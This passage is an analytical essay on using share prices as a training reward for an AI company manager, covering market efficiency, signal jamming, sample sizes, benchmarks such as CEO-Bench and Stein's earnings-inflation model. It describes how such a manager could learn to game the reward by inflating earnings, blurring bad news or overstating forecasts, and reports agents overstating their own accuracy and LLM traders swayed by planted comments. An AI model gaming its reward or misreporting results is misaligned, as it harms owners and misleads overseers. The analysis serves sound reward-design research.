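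Robert Shiller (1981) raised a more damaging objection in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to Be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* For each year since 1871, he calculated what American shares would have been worth to somebody who knew all the dividends that companies went on to pay, discounted at a constant rate. Call this figure $P^*$. If the actual price $P$ is the best forecast of $P^*$, then the forecast error $u$ must be unrelated to $P$, because otherwise investors could use the price to improve the forecast. It follows that

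$$\text{Var}(P^*) = \text{Var}(P) + \text{Var}(u) \geq \text{Var}(P)$$

Forecasts should therefore vary less than the thing they forecast, but Shiller found that share prices were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain.

Some critics objected to Shiller's statistics. Terry Marsh and Robert Merton (1986) pointed out that managers deliberately smooth dividends, so dividends can stay steady while the company's value swings widely. Allan Kleidon (1986) simulated markets with perfectly rational prices and showed that these prices could fail Shiller's test when dividends wander instead of returning to a stable trend. In later tests that allowed for wandering dividends, including some by Shiller and John Campbell, expected dividends still explained only part of the movement in prices.

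The other main reply is that the required return changes. In the example above, if frightened investors demand 9% instead of 8%, fundamental value falls from 100 to 4 / (0.09 − 0.04) = 80, with no change in expected dividends. This theory is respectable but hard to refute, because nobody can observe the required return directly. Fama noted in 1970 that every test of efficiency is also a test of the assumed model of returns. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, give the modern version of the theory as "price equals expected discounted payoff", so much of its explanation of prices depends on the discount rate.

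Who won this argument matters less for an AI manager than one might expect. If a share price falls 20% because investors became frightened, the fall is not evidence about the manager's decisions, whether or not the fear was rational. Shiller's evidence also concerns the market as a whole, and a reward based on relative TSR removes price movements that a company shares with its peers. It does not remove the effect of investors' enthusiasm for particular kinds of decision, such as entering a fashionable industry, and a manager can learn to produce that kind of pricing error.

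### What investors can see, and who shows it to them

Cutting maintenance, like cancelling good research, can raise this year's profit while lowering the company's value, because the breakdowns come later. If investors see only the profit, the price will probably rise. Semi-strong efficiency doesn't help, because the maintenance schedule isn't public. Strong efficiency would, but it requires someone who knows the schedule to trade on it, and insider trading law forbids most of those people from doing so. An owner could inform investors by publishing the AI manager's decision logs, but rivals could read them too.

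Investors eventually see the breakdowns, so a reward measured over a long enough period might still reflect the mistake. In the meantime, they rely heavily on information from the company, whose manager prepares the accounts and times the announcements. If investors know that managers' forecasts run 5% too high, they can subtract 5%, and the price will be right on average. The manager may still have to exaggerate, because investors assume exaggeration and would discount an honest forecast too. This problem is called signal jamming.

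But investors base their allowance on their experience with human managers. If they deduct 5 for overstatement and an AI manager overstates by 12, the price is 7 too high. Training would reinforce whatever produced the extra 7 until investors noticed.

### When the board reacts to the price

Suppose investors know that a company's policy is bad. The company is worth 60 if the board leaves the policy alone and 95 if the board corrects it. The board knows less than investors do, so it corrects the policy only if the share price falls below 80.

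| What investors expect | Price | What the board does | What the company is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board will correct the policy | 95 | Nothing | 60 |
| The board will do nothing | 60 | Corrects the policy | 95 |

Neither row is consistent. If investors expect a correction, they pay 95, so the board sees no problem and makes no correction. If they expect no correction, the price falls to 60 and the board makes one. A price of 80 would be right if the board then corrected the policy with probability 4/7, since 60 + 4/7 × 35 = 80, but under the rule the board does nothing at 80.

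*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses a more general version of this problem, in which the board also has some information of its own and acts on its best judgement. It credits a 1997 paper on monetary policy by Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford with the observation that no consistent price may exist. Its main example is a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive. A middling price might mean that the chief executive is bad but investors expect the board to act, or that the chief executive is not bad enough to replace.

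Bond and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how good the board's own information is. A board with fairly precise information can tell the two cases apart and learn the rest from the price. With moderately precise information, it may misread the market and step in too often or too rarely. With poor information, it cannot use the price to carry out the policy it wants. This is a problem for an owner who chose the share price as a reward to avoid judging the AI manager's decisions, because the price is most useful to owners who could already judge those decisions reasonably well.

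The problem affects the reward even when the board acts correctly. If the board discovers the bad policy itself and everyone expects it to step in, the price is 95, and the AI manager receives the same reward as if it had chosen a policy worth 95 on its own. Retraining has a similar effect. If investors expect training to remove bad policies soon after they appear, a bad policy will barely lower the price, so the price will provide little training signal.

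Bond and colleagues suggest several remedies. The board could publish what it knows, watch the prices of several of the company's securities, or set up a prediction market with a contract that pays out only if the board steps in. If the shares trade at 95, an expensive contract means investors expect the board to step in, while a nearly worthless one means they think the policy is good as it is.

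Investors do seem to price in this kind of rescue. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, by Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, studies takeovers, in which a bidder buys a company and often replaces its management. Low prices attract bidders, but the hope of a bid raises the price, so a simple comparison finds only a weak link between low prices and takeovers. To separate the two effects, the paper uses price changes caused by investors withdrawing money from mutual funds. It finds that a fall in valuation from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the chance of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6%.

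Traders may also do less research if they expect the board to act. In the example, a trader who discovers the bad policy early can gain 35 per share by betting on a fall from 95 to 60, but gains nothing if the board fixes the policy. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) models this effect for governments that use prices to decide when to step in, and finds that it can make prices less informative.

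### Whether AI investors find what prices miss

AI investors could strengthen the premise that the price is the best available estimate, since they read more than human analysts and cost less. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, tested whether an AI system could find information that prices did not yet reflect. Every night from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked a leading American model to search the web and rate each of the roughly 1,000 companies in the Russell 1000 index from −5 to +5. They calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-rated shares at the next morning's opening price and holding them until the following morning.

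The 20 shares gained about 50% over the nine months, against 26% for the index. The excess return after adjusting for standard risk factors is 0.184% a day in the paper's text but 0.334% in its tables. Both figures are large, and Chen and Pu estimate trading costs at less than a tenth of the excess return. The result is evidence against semi-strong efficiency, even for some of the most heavily traded shares in the world. It also suggests that prices would absorb public information faster if more investors used such systems.

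But the model could pick only winners, since the shares it rated lowest did not do significantly worse than their risk would predict. Chen and Pu suggest that good news tends to be clear, while companies blur bad news and social media adds noise to it. If so, AI investors would price an AI manager's successes faster than its failures, which would give the manager a reason to blur bad news too. However, the test was short, covering only nine months in a rising market. A model may also be able to predict tomorrow's price by predicting what will excite other investors, without knowing what the company is worth.

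*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) reports weaker results from a harder test. The researchers gave AI agents data on futures contracts with the names and dates hidden, so that the agents could not rely on remembering what had happened. The agents built models to predict which contracts would do best over the next 20 days, then staked virtual money on their predictions. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 made an average return of 20.2%, and those on GPT-5.6 Sol made 2.2%, but none beat the benchmark model. The company that runs the platform built that model and employs all three researchers.

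The agents had real but modest skill. In a version without staking, their predictions were better than chance in all four test periods in 98% of valid runs. But in 39 of the 162 runs where agents reported how accurate they expected to be, they overstated the correlation between their predictions and the outcomes by more than 0.2, when the true figure was typically a little over 0.1. An investor who trusted those reports would bet far too much. In most of the 39, the agents had tested themselves on days scattered among the days they had trained on, which makes prediction look easier than it is.

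### What prices reveal when everybody uses AI

Even good forecasts can make the price less useful as a reward. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) separates the information in a price into private observations, such as an investor's discovery that a supplier has unusually strong orders, and analysis of public records that anyone could read but few can analyse well. When an AI system can already predict most of a company's sales from public records, the supplier's news changes the sales forecast less, so the investor trades less on it and less of it reaches the price.

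In Shimao's model, prices reveal private information about 16% less precisely (2.07, down from 2.47) after investors adopt stronger AI and retrain it on the new prices. In a related calculation, an observer who cannot do the advanced analysis learns about 36% more from the price than before, because the price now reflects other people's analysis. Simulated markets with trained neural networks showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. In a variation on Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger system in these simulations fell by 44% as more competitors used one.

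The evidence from outside the simulations is more limited. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data on a company and a made-up private estimate of its next earnings. Across 50 cases, the newer model's forecast moved about 6% less in response to the estimate. In data on 58,807 company quarters, adding the share price and other market data cut the error of a simple earnings forecast by 0.60%, but that of a more sophisticated one by only 0.14%.

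This weakens one of the best arguments for the share price, Holmstrom and Tirole's point that it contains information about performance that nobody could get from the accounts. If AI trading shifts prices towards what is already in the public record, an owner with a good AI analyst could get more and more of that information without the market. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites research in which AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. The two findings are compatible if the improvement comes mainly from better analysis of public records.

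### Bubbles among language-model traders

Human traders in laboratory markets often produce bubbles, even when they have enough information to work out what the asset is worth. In early experiments with language models, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that the models generally priced an asset near its fundamental value and showed only a weak tendency towards bubbles.

Two studies from April 2026 found that how accurately AI traders price a share depends heavily on the model. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran markets of 20 traders over 20 rounds with 14 different models. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round and cash earned 5%, so the share was always worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. DeepSeek V3 traders priced it almost perfectly. With Llama 3.1 70B, the price was typically off by about 11, but with the newer Llama 3.3 70B it was almost exactly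 right. Across the models, traders expected recent price rises to continue. Ouyang and Sui shrank the bubbles by telling traders to concentrate on fundamentals, and enlarged them by encouraging traders to follow trends.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which forecasts partly fulfil themselves. Six traders predict the next price, and the current price is

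$$p_t = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,e}_{t+1} + 3}{1.05}$$

where $\bar{p}^{\,e}_{t+1}$ is their average prediction and 3 is the average dividend. If everybody predicts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If everybody predicts 200, the price is about 193, so a wild forecast comes nearly true. Of 15 models, five produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Three priced the asset at or very near 60, and the other seven avoided bubbles but made biased forecasts.

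When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced bubbles in markets of their own copies. Gemini 3 Flash always predicted exactly 60 in a market of its own copies. Among five copies of Qwen3-14B, which does produce bubbles, it soon switched from 60 to predicting what the others would predict, and it earned more than they did. The bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and the bubbles grew more slowly.

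So a trader that can work out fundamental value won't necessarily trade on it. When the other traders are wrong, following them can be more profitable. These markets are very simple, and the best models of late 2026 are stronger than the ones tested. But real companies don't have a constant value that a trader can find by dividing one number by another, so traders have more reason to rely on each other's opinions.

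### When AI investors make the same mistake

A price averages the opinions of many investors, which helps only if their mistakes differ. If each of $N$ investors makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding investors shrinks the first term but not the second. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated the second term by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measuring the part of their trades that did not respond to mispricing. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. More capable models were also more alike, whether or not they came from the same company, though this trend is tentative because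 the study covered only seven models.

Ross and colleagues then ran markets with different mixes of language models and traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the models received a noisy signal of it. The more models there were, the closer the price stayed to the value. With models alone, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

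In another version, every model also read eight comments in each round claiming that the signal overstated the value by 25% to 30%. With models alone, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The test was harsh because the comments were unanimous and told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage may come from models following instructions. Real investors read more varied sources, but most start their research on a company with what it has published.

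## How much can be learned from a share price

Even if investors price a company correctly, its share price moves mostly for reasons unrelated to its manager, such as a change in interest rates, a competitor's failure or a court ruling. A training process that rewards the manager for the share price also rewards it for these events, so the process needs enough observations for the luck to average out.

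### Counting company-years

A share's volatility is the standard deviation of its return, roughly the size of a typical swing in a year. Suppose a manager adds $\mu$ to the yearly return and volatility is $\sigma$. Over $n$ company-years (one company for one year each), luck leaves a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in the average return. Statisticians usually take an effect seriously once it is about two standard errors from zero, which requires

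$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

A manager who adds 2% a year is very good. At a company worth 10 billion, that is 200 million a year. With volatility of 30%, detecting this manager's effect at two standard errors takes (2 × 30/2)² = 900 company-years of returns. If the owner measures relative total shareholder return instead, and this lowers volatility to 25%, it takes 625.

Real shares are somewhat more volatile. *Idiosyncratic Equity Risk Two Decades Later* (Campbell, Lettau and colleagues, 2022) splits the volatility of American shares since 1997 into 18% from the market, 14% from the industry and 28% from the company itself. Volatilities combine by adding their squares, so a typical share has a total volatility of about 36%, and the test needs 1,300 company-years. A perfect peer group would remove the market and industry components, but the test would still need 784. Even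 with these counts, a manager whose true contribution is exactly two standard errors passes only half the time. For an 80% chance of passing at 30% volatility, the test needs about 1,800 company-years.

No human chief executive provides that much data. *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (Daniel, Li and Naveen, 2020) reports an average tenure of 9.4 years in its American sample. Over nine years at 30% volatility, a manager who adds 2% a year to shareholder returns outperforms one who adds nothing only about 56% of the time.

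An AI manager could run 900 companies at once and produce 900 annual returns in one year, but shares tend to rise and fall together. If market volatility is 18%, the average return for one year is typically off by about 18 percentage points, however many companies it covers. Comparing each company with its peers removes the market's movement, but it shows the AI's effect only if other managers run the peers. If copies of the same system run all the companies and each adds 2%, their relative returns average zero. The owner would have to leave some similar companies under other managers, ideally choosing those companies at random.

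Even then, 900 company-years are only enough to tell whether the manager is good overall. Training also has to identify which decisions were good. In the example, a decision that adds 0.1% to the company's value is worth 10 million, but detecting it in yearly returns would take 360,000 company-years. Reinforcement learning doesn't require statistical proof, but averaging out the errors in its adjustments takes about as much data as detecting the effect would.

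### Rewarding the announcement

Measuring the price over a shorter period reduces the noise. Yearly volatility of 30% is about 1.89% per trading day. If a manager's announcements are worth 0.5% each on average, the formula gives (3.78/0.5)² = 57 announcements, which ten companies could make in a year. For the decision worth 0.1%, it gives about 1,400 similar announcements instead of 360,000 company-years.

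Anybody training an AI manager on share prices therefore has a strong reason to reward the reaction to each announcement rather than wait for the decision's results. That is reasonable only if the reaction predicts the results, and for acquisitions it apparently doesn't. *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2020) compared the share price reaction to more than 47,000 American acquisition announcements with the buyer's later profitability and with whether the buyer had to write down the value of what it bought within five years. The reaction had essentially no relation to either.

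A basic model using facts known on the day a deal was announced, such as its relative size and how the buyer paid, predicted outcomes reasonably well. When Ben-David and colleagues sorted buyers by this model's predictions, the top and bottom groups' returns over the next five years differed by 7.9 to 10.7 percentage points. When they sorted by the price reaction, the difference was only 0.8 to 2.8 points. A rule of completing the deals investors liked and dropping the ones they disliked did about 5% worse over five years than the opposite rule.

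The likely reason is that an announcement also reveals something about the buyer. A company may buy a competitor because its own research has failed, and investors who learn of the deal also learn of the failure. In *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, a summary of the published version, Ben-David gives the example of Microsoft's purchase of CyberX for $160 million. Microsoft's shares rose 2.25%, or $33.5 billion, which can't be the profit on a $160 million deal. The purchase price was about 0.01% of Microsoft's value. A training process would need more than 100,000 similar announcements to detect a gain or loss of that size in one-day returns.

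More data doesn't help if the share price reaction doesn't measure the quality of the decision. After 57 announcements, a developer might be quite confident that investors like a manager's acquisitions and still not know whether the acquisitions are good. The study covers only acquisitions, though, and its accounting measures are imperfect because managers have some choice over when to write down a loss. The reaction may be a better guide when a decision is large relative to the company and reveals little else about it.

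### Surprise and merit

A price change measures the difference between the news and what investors already expected. Suppose a new factory would add 10 to a company's share price, and investors think there is an 80% chance that the manager will build it. The price already includes 8. It rises by 2 if the manager builds the factory and falls by 8 if the manager abandons it. Building is still better by 10, so the reward ranks the two choices correctly. (Developers of reinforcement learning systems often subtract the expected reward on purpose, because this reduces noise without changing which action looks best.)

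Comparing managers is harder. If investors work out that an AI manager adds 2% a year, they will pay for the future gains immediately, and the share price will jump when the board announces the appointment. The manager is then rewarded for years of good decisions before making any of them. Afterwards the shares earn a normal return, and even 10,000 company-years of returns would not reveal the manager's skill. The figure of 900 therefore assumes that investors never recognise that skill.

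An owner who chooses between AI managers by TSR has the same problem. A mediocre system that investors expected to be terrible will earn a higher return than an excellent one that performs exactly as expected.

### Which news moves the price

Investors care about what a company is worth, which is separate from whether its manager deserves the credit. *On the Efficiency of Stock-Based Compensation* (Paul, 1992) showed that when a manager is paid in shares and investors can observe all of the company's projects equally precisely, a project's weight in the manager's pay doesn't depend on how much the manager's effort contributes to it. The projects that reveal least about effort then get the most weight.

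The reason is that investors react most to news about whatever they were most unsure of. If $v$ is the variance of a project's profit before the news, and $s$ is the variance of the error in the news, the price moves by a fraction

$$w = \frac{v}{v+s}$$

of any surprise. Imagine a company with an oil field and a cost-cutting programme. The oil field's profit depends mostly on the oil price and has a standard deviation of 100 million. The programme's profit depends mostly on the manager and has a standard deviation of 10 million. The news about each has a typical error of 50 million. Then $w$ is 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8 for the oil field and 100 / 2,600 = 0.04 for the programme. If the manager does work that adds 10 million to the oil field, the price rises by about 8 million on average, but the same improvement in the programme raises it by only about 0.4 million.

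An AI manager rewarded in training for these price changes would learn to neglect the programme, even though its decisions matter most there. The effect shrinks once investors see the actual profits, so it is worst when the reward comes early. Paul also finds that investors have the greatest incentive to research the projects that are least informative about the manager, which makes the effect worse.

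### Luck in executives' results

Boards face the same difficulty in judging people. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan divided a company's performance into three parts:

$$\text{performance} = \text{manager's actions} + b \times \text{observable luck} + \text{noise}$$

where $b$ is the company's sensitivity to luck. For an oil company, observable luck includes the oil price. A board could subtract that part before setting pay, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found that executives' pay rose with it. American data from 1997 to 2016 show the same pattern in the first decade and a much weaker one in the second.

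Later researchers reported that boards reward good luck more than they punish bad luck. A training reward that includes good luck and ignores bad luck teaches a system to gamble, whereas luck that counts equally in both directions only slows learning. Daniel and colleagues tested the claim about boards in more than 200 ways and found no such asymmetry. But they too had to count as skill any return that industry and market returns don't explain, so their measure of skill includes noise.

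Researchers also disagree about how much chief executives matter. Markus Fitza (2014) found that the standard method attributed 17.7% of the variation in return on assets (profit as a share of a company's assets) to chief executives. When Fitza replaced the real profits with random numbers, the method still attributed 13.3% of the variation to chief executives. Fitza could distinguish an effect of 3.9% to 5.0% from chance.

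Short tenures explain most of this. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) uses a similar sample, in which each chief executive has about 5.6 years of results. The average of 5.6 random numbers has about 18% of the variance of a single one, and the standard method credits executives with much of that. Quigley and Graffin used a different method that allows for the small samples, and it attributed 0.1% of the variation to chief executives in random data and 21.8% in real data.

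Fitza replies in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017) that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. Quigley and Graffin admit that some luck can last for most of a CEO's tenure. A CEO may inherit a predecessor's successful product or, as Mary Barra did at General Motors, a safety recall. But they expect such luck to hide skill about as often as it creates the appearance of skill.

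A chief executive one standard deviation better than average would stand out after about nine years of profits on Quigley and Graffin's estimates, but it would take closer to 50 on Fitza's 2014 figures. Both are far below 625, partly because such an executive is exceptional, adding 3.7 percentage points to return on assets every year. Share prices are noisier than profits, but once investors know about an inherited product they price it in, so the same piece of luck doesn't raise returns year after year.

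With AI managers, the system's own behaviour adds another source of luck. In *CEO-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, although all three used the same random seed for the simulated market. A buyer who saw only one run could have judged the model either a success or a failure, depending on the run.

### Training in a simulated market

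A simulator can produce 900 company-years overnight. It can also replay the same year with one decision changed, which removes most of the effect of luck. But it has no investors with their own money at stake, so its designers have to write a rule that sets the share price. A system trained in the simulator learns to maximise whatever that rule rewards.

The 2024 simulation in which GPT-4o played a chief executive had such a rule. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues, describes a game based on the American car industry. Each round represented a year and offered more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions. Players had to maximise market value and avoid dismissal by a virtual board, which had its own performance targets. The game calculated market value from sustainable growth and free cash flow,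 the cash left over after investment.

Between February and July 2024, 344 people played, including students from Central and South Asia and senior executives at a South Asian bank. The researchers compared GPT-4o with just four of them, the two best students and two executives. GPT-4o beat them on nearly every measure and passed the best student's market share and profitability three rounds early. But the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. After its early successes, GPT-4o kept pushing for growth and profit, and then a simulated Covid-19 shock cut demand and prices. The best students had kept their inventories low, avoided rigid contracts and expanded cautiously. The executives made much the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board dismissed them early too.

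Four people are too few to generalize about AI and human managers, and the best two students out of such a large group were probably lucky as well as good. GPT-4o is also long out of date, and it had instructions but no training on the game. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), Mudassir founded the company that designed the game. The result is more useful as an example of a pricing rule. A formula based on growth and free cash flow does not reflect the value of flexible contracts until a shock arrives. Real investors might have marked the shares down earlier if they had noticed the risk.

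*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* publishes its valuation formula, which makes the problem easier to see. A company that survives all 132 months receives a score of

$$5R + C - 5{,}000N$$

where $R$ is revenue over the last twelve months, $C$ is cash, and $N$ is the number of times the model called on its finance team for information. The formula subtracts nothing for debt or for newly issued shares, so a loan that arrives in the last month raises the score by its full amount. Two finance professionals who played the game averaged $152 million, of which $137 million was cash, after raising $207 million from lenders and investors. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged $79 million after raising $92 million. In both cases the company raised more money than its final valuation.

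This shortcut is tolerable in a test of whether models can keep a company solvent, because most of the models failed by raising too little money. But a system trained on the score would learn to raise as much as it could, whether or not the company had a use for it. The paper warns that its benchmark could encourage systems that fit the simulator but fail elsewhere.

*CEO-Bench* uses a simpler measure, cash on the final day, and two of the three most profitable runs ended with no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Real investors would have valued that company at roughly its cash, and Claude Fable 5's company at more than its cash because it still had customers.

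Designers could replace the formula with simulated investors. If those investors are language models, an AI manager might learn to persuade them to pay a higher price. *CEO-Bench* avoided language-model judges for a similar reason, noting that a simulated supplier in Vending-Bench can reward unrealistic promises. *AlphaManager* used a network trained on real market values, which is closer to a real market, but the network's errors become part of the training objective.

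An owner can test a simulator-trained manager by putting it in charge of real companies. If the manager outperforms its peers by 2% a year, confirming that advantage will take about 625 company-years.

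## Why rewarding the price distorts decisions even when investors are not fooled

More data averages out luck, but it also lets a training process identify more precisely what raises the share price, including actions that damage the company. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that a manager who cares about the share price can have reason to inflate profits even when rational investors see through the inflation. Many economists had believed that such a manager would gain nothing by it. Stein's model of signal jamming shows how much this distortion can cost shareholders even when investors are right on average.

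### How the model works

A company's earnings in any year have a lasting part, such as the custom of regular clients, and a temporary part, such as the effect of a mild winter. Nobody can see the two parts separately. Investors treat good earnings as partial evidence of a lasting improvement, so when earnings come in 1 higher than expected, they raise their forecast for every later year by some fraction $\alpha$. In the model this fraction is

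$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{q^2}{4} + q} - \frac{q}{2}$$

where $q$ is the variance of lasting changes in earnings divided by the variance of temporary ones. If $q$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is also 0.5. An extra 0.5 every year, discounted at 10%, is worth 0.5 / 0.10 = 5. One more unit of earnings this year therefore adds 5 to the company's market value.

The manager can produce that unit by borrowing it from next year's earnings. Raising this year's earnings by $b$ reduces next year's by $c(b)$. The first unit costs no more than an ordinary loan, but each further unit costs more because the manager has to give up better and better investments. The company is worth most when $b$ is zero.

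The model depends on investors being unable to see $b$. Stein's examples are a company that spends less on client service, and one that sets its prices too high and loses market share later. In the accounts, both companies appear to be doing well. A new factory is easy to see, so Stein expects managers not to cut that kind of investment.

Finally, the manager sells a fraction $\pi$ of their own shares at today's price and keeps the rest. The fraction can also stand for other reasons to care about today's price, such as a possible takeover or a bonus that depends on it. The manager's best choice of $b$ satisfies

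$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1 + \frac{\pi\alpha}{r}\right)$$

where $r$ is the discount rate and $c'(b)$ is next year's cost of the last unit borrowed. Subtracting 1 from $c'(b)$ gives the return that the manager demands from an investment investors cannot see. A manager with no interest in today's price ($\pi = 0$) demands $r$, which is right for shareholders. With $r$ at 10%, $\alpha$ at 0.5 and only a tenth of the shares for sale, the manager demands 83%. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the figure is 34%. Few real companies can be turning down that many good investments, so either investors see most of what companies spend or managers care less about today's price than these numbers assume.

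### A simplified version with numbers

The trap is easier to see in a simplified version that leaves out the sequence of years. The manager puts weight $w$ on today's price and $1-w$ on the company's later value. Each unit of inflated earnings lifts the price by $a$, and inflating by $b$ destroys value of $(k/2)b^2$. The manager then maximises

$$w\,a\,b - (1-w)\,\frac{k}{2}\,b^2$$

and the best choice is

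$$b = \frac{w\,a}{(1-w)\,k}$$

With $w = 0.5$, $a = 5$ and $k = 1$, the manager inflates earnings by 5 and destroys 12.5 of value. Investors can do this calculation too, so they deduct 5 from reported earnings and mark the shares down by the 12.5 they expect to lose. The table compares the possible outcomes with that of an honest company that investors trust.

| What investors expect | What the manager does | Price today | Later value | Manager's score |
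|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | Does not inflate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No inflation | Inflates by 5 | +25 | −12.5 | +6.25 |
| Inflation of 5 | Does not inflate | −37.5 | 0 | −18.75 |
| Inflation of 5 | Inflates by 5 | −12.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

Whatever investors expect, the manager scores 6.25 more by inflating. This leads to the bottom row, where investors price the company exactly right but everybody is worse off than in the top row. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and end up with an outcome that both dislike.

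Reducing the harm from each unit of inflation increases the total loss. If $k$ falls to 0.5, that harm halves, but the manager now inflates by 10 and the loss doubles to 25.

The weight on today's price matters even more. With $a = 5$ and $k = 1$:

| Weight on today's price | Inflation | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 1,012.5 |
| 0.99 | 495 | 122,512.5 |

A company worth 1,000 would not survive a weight of 0.9. At a weight of 1, the model puts no limit on $b$. Likewise, the right-hand side of Stein's own equation grows without limit as $\pi$ approaches 1. A training process that rewards a system for one price change and ignores everything afterwards sets the weight at exactly 1.

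In practice, several things would stop the manager sooner. A company has only so much maintenance, research and client service to cut, and large cuts become visible when machines break and customers complain. $a$ would also fall. Investors in the model know exactly how much inflation to expect, so earnings remain as informative as before. Real investors would have to guess, and the less they trusted reported earnings, the less the price would respond to them. Auditors and courts limit false accounts, though they do little to prevent cuts in client service. But most of these limits take effect only after the manager has done considerable damage. A reward that also counts later prices works earlier, because some of the damage then reduces the manager's own reward, by an amount that depends on the period the reward covers.

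### What a rising price does not rule out

Stein accepts that share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment, but argues that this can happen even when managers underinvest. Jensen had argued in 1986 that, because of these rises, managers who want a high share price have no reason to underinvest. If a manager approves only projects that return more than 34%, investors learn from each approval that the project is very profitable, so the shares should rise more than they would for a manager who approved everything above 10%. An owner who sees the price jump at each of an AI manager's announcements therefore can't tell from those jumps whether it turned down good projects.

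Jensen's other example was young biotechnology companies, which can lose money for years and still have high share prices. Their current earnings reveal little about their future, so $\alpha$ is low and inflating earnings does little to raise the price. An established manufacturer's earnings are much more informative, so the temptation to inflate them is greater. On this account, an AI manager rewarded for the price would do more harm at a predictable company than at a start-up.

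Stein's one case study is of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that began financing small technology companies in 1980. At first, Analog's reported profit did not include their losses. After accounting rules changed in 1985, it did, and the losses reduced reported profit by an average of 18% over the next three years. The small companies themselves had not changed when the rule did, but Analog's new investment in such companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its spending on its own research kept growing. A single company is weak evidence, and Stein asks for a broader study.

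### What finance executives admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. They asked what each company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss its earnings target. About 80% said their company would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 8% said it would change accounting assumptions. Separately, 78% said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

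One question came close to testing Stein's idea directly. The executives had to imagine a project that returns 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%, so the project is worth doing. Analysts expect the company to earn $1.90 a share this quarter, and taking the project would reduce earnings by 10 cents a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average stated chance of taking it |
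|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The drop from 80% to 59% reflects the importance of the target itself, which Stein's model leaves out. The last row fits the model better, because in the model every cent of earnings affects the price, whether or not the company is near a target. A company heading for $1.40 will miss its target by a wide margin anyway, so a manager who cared only about the target would go ahead with the project. Graham and colleagues expected more managers to do so than did.

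In the interviews, executives said investors assume that every healthy company can find an extra cent or two when it needs to, and so conclude that a company that misses by a cent must be hiding something worse. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) describes asking executives about a possible way out. A company that narrowly missed its target would tell analysts that it could have used five accounting methods and five spending cuts to hit it, but had chosen not to. No chief financial officer thought this was credible. This is the third row of the table above, where an honest company is penalized because the others inflate their results. One prominent company had enough money for four very valuable projects but took only two, because its chief financial officer was worried about the next few quarters' targets.

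Only about one in ten of the executives approached filled in the survey, and people don't always do what they say they might. But the executives had little reason to exaggerate a fault. The survey also followed the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, which may have made executives readier to admit to spending cuts than to accounting tricks. Later research that Graham and colleagues cite found that after Enron the market stopped paying a premium for exactly meeting analysts' forecasts, so the temptation to cut spending to meet them may have weakened.

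### Whether equity pay leads to false accounts

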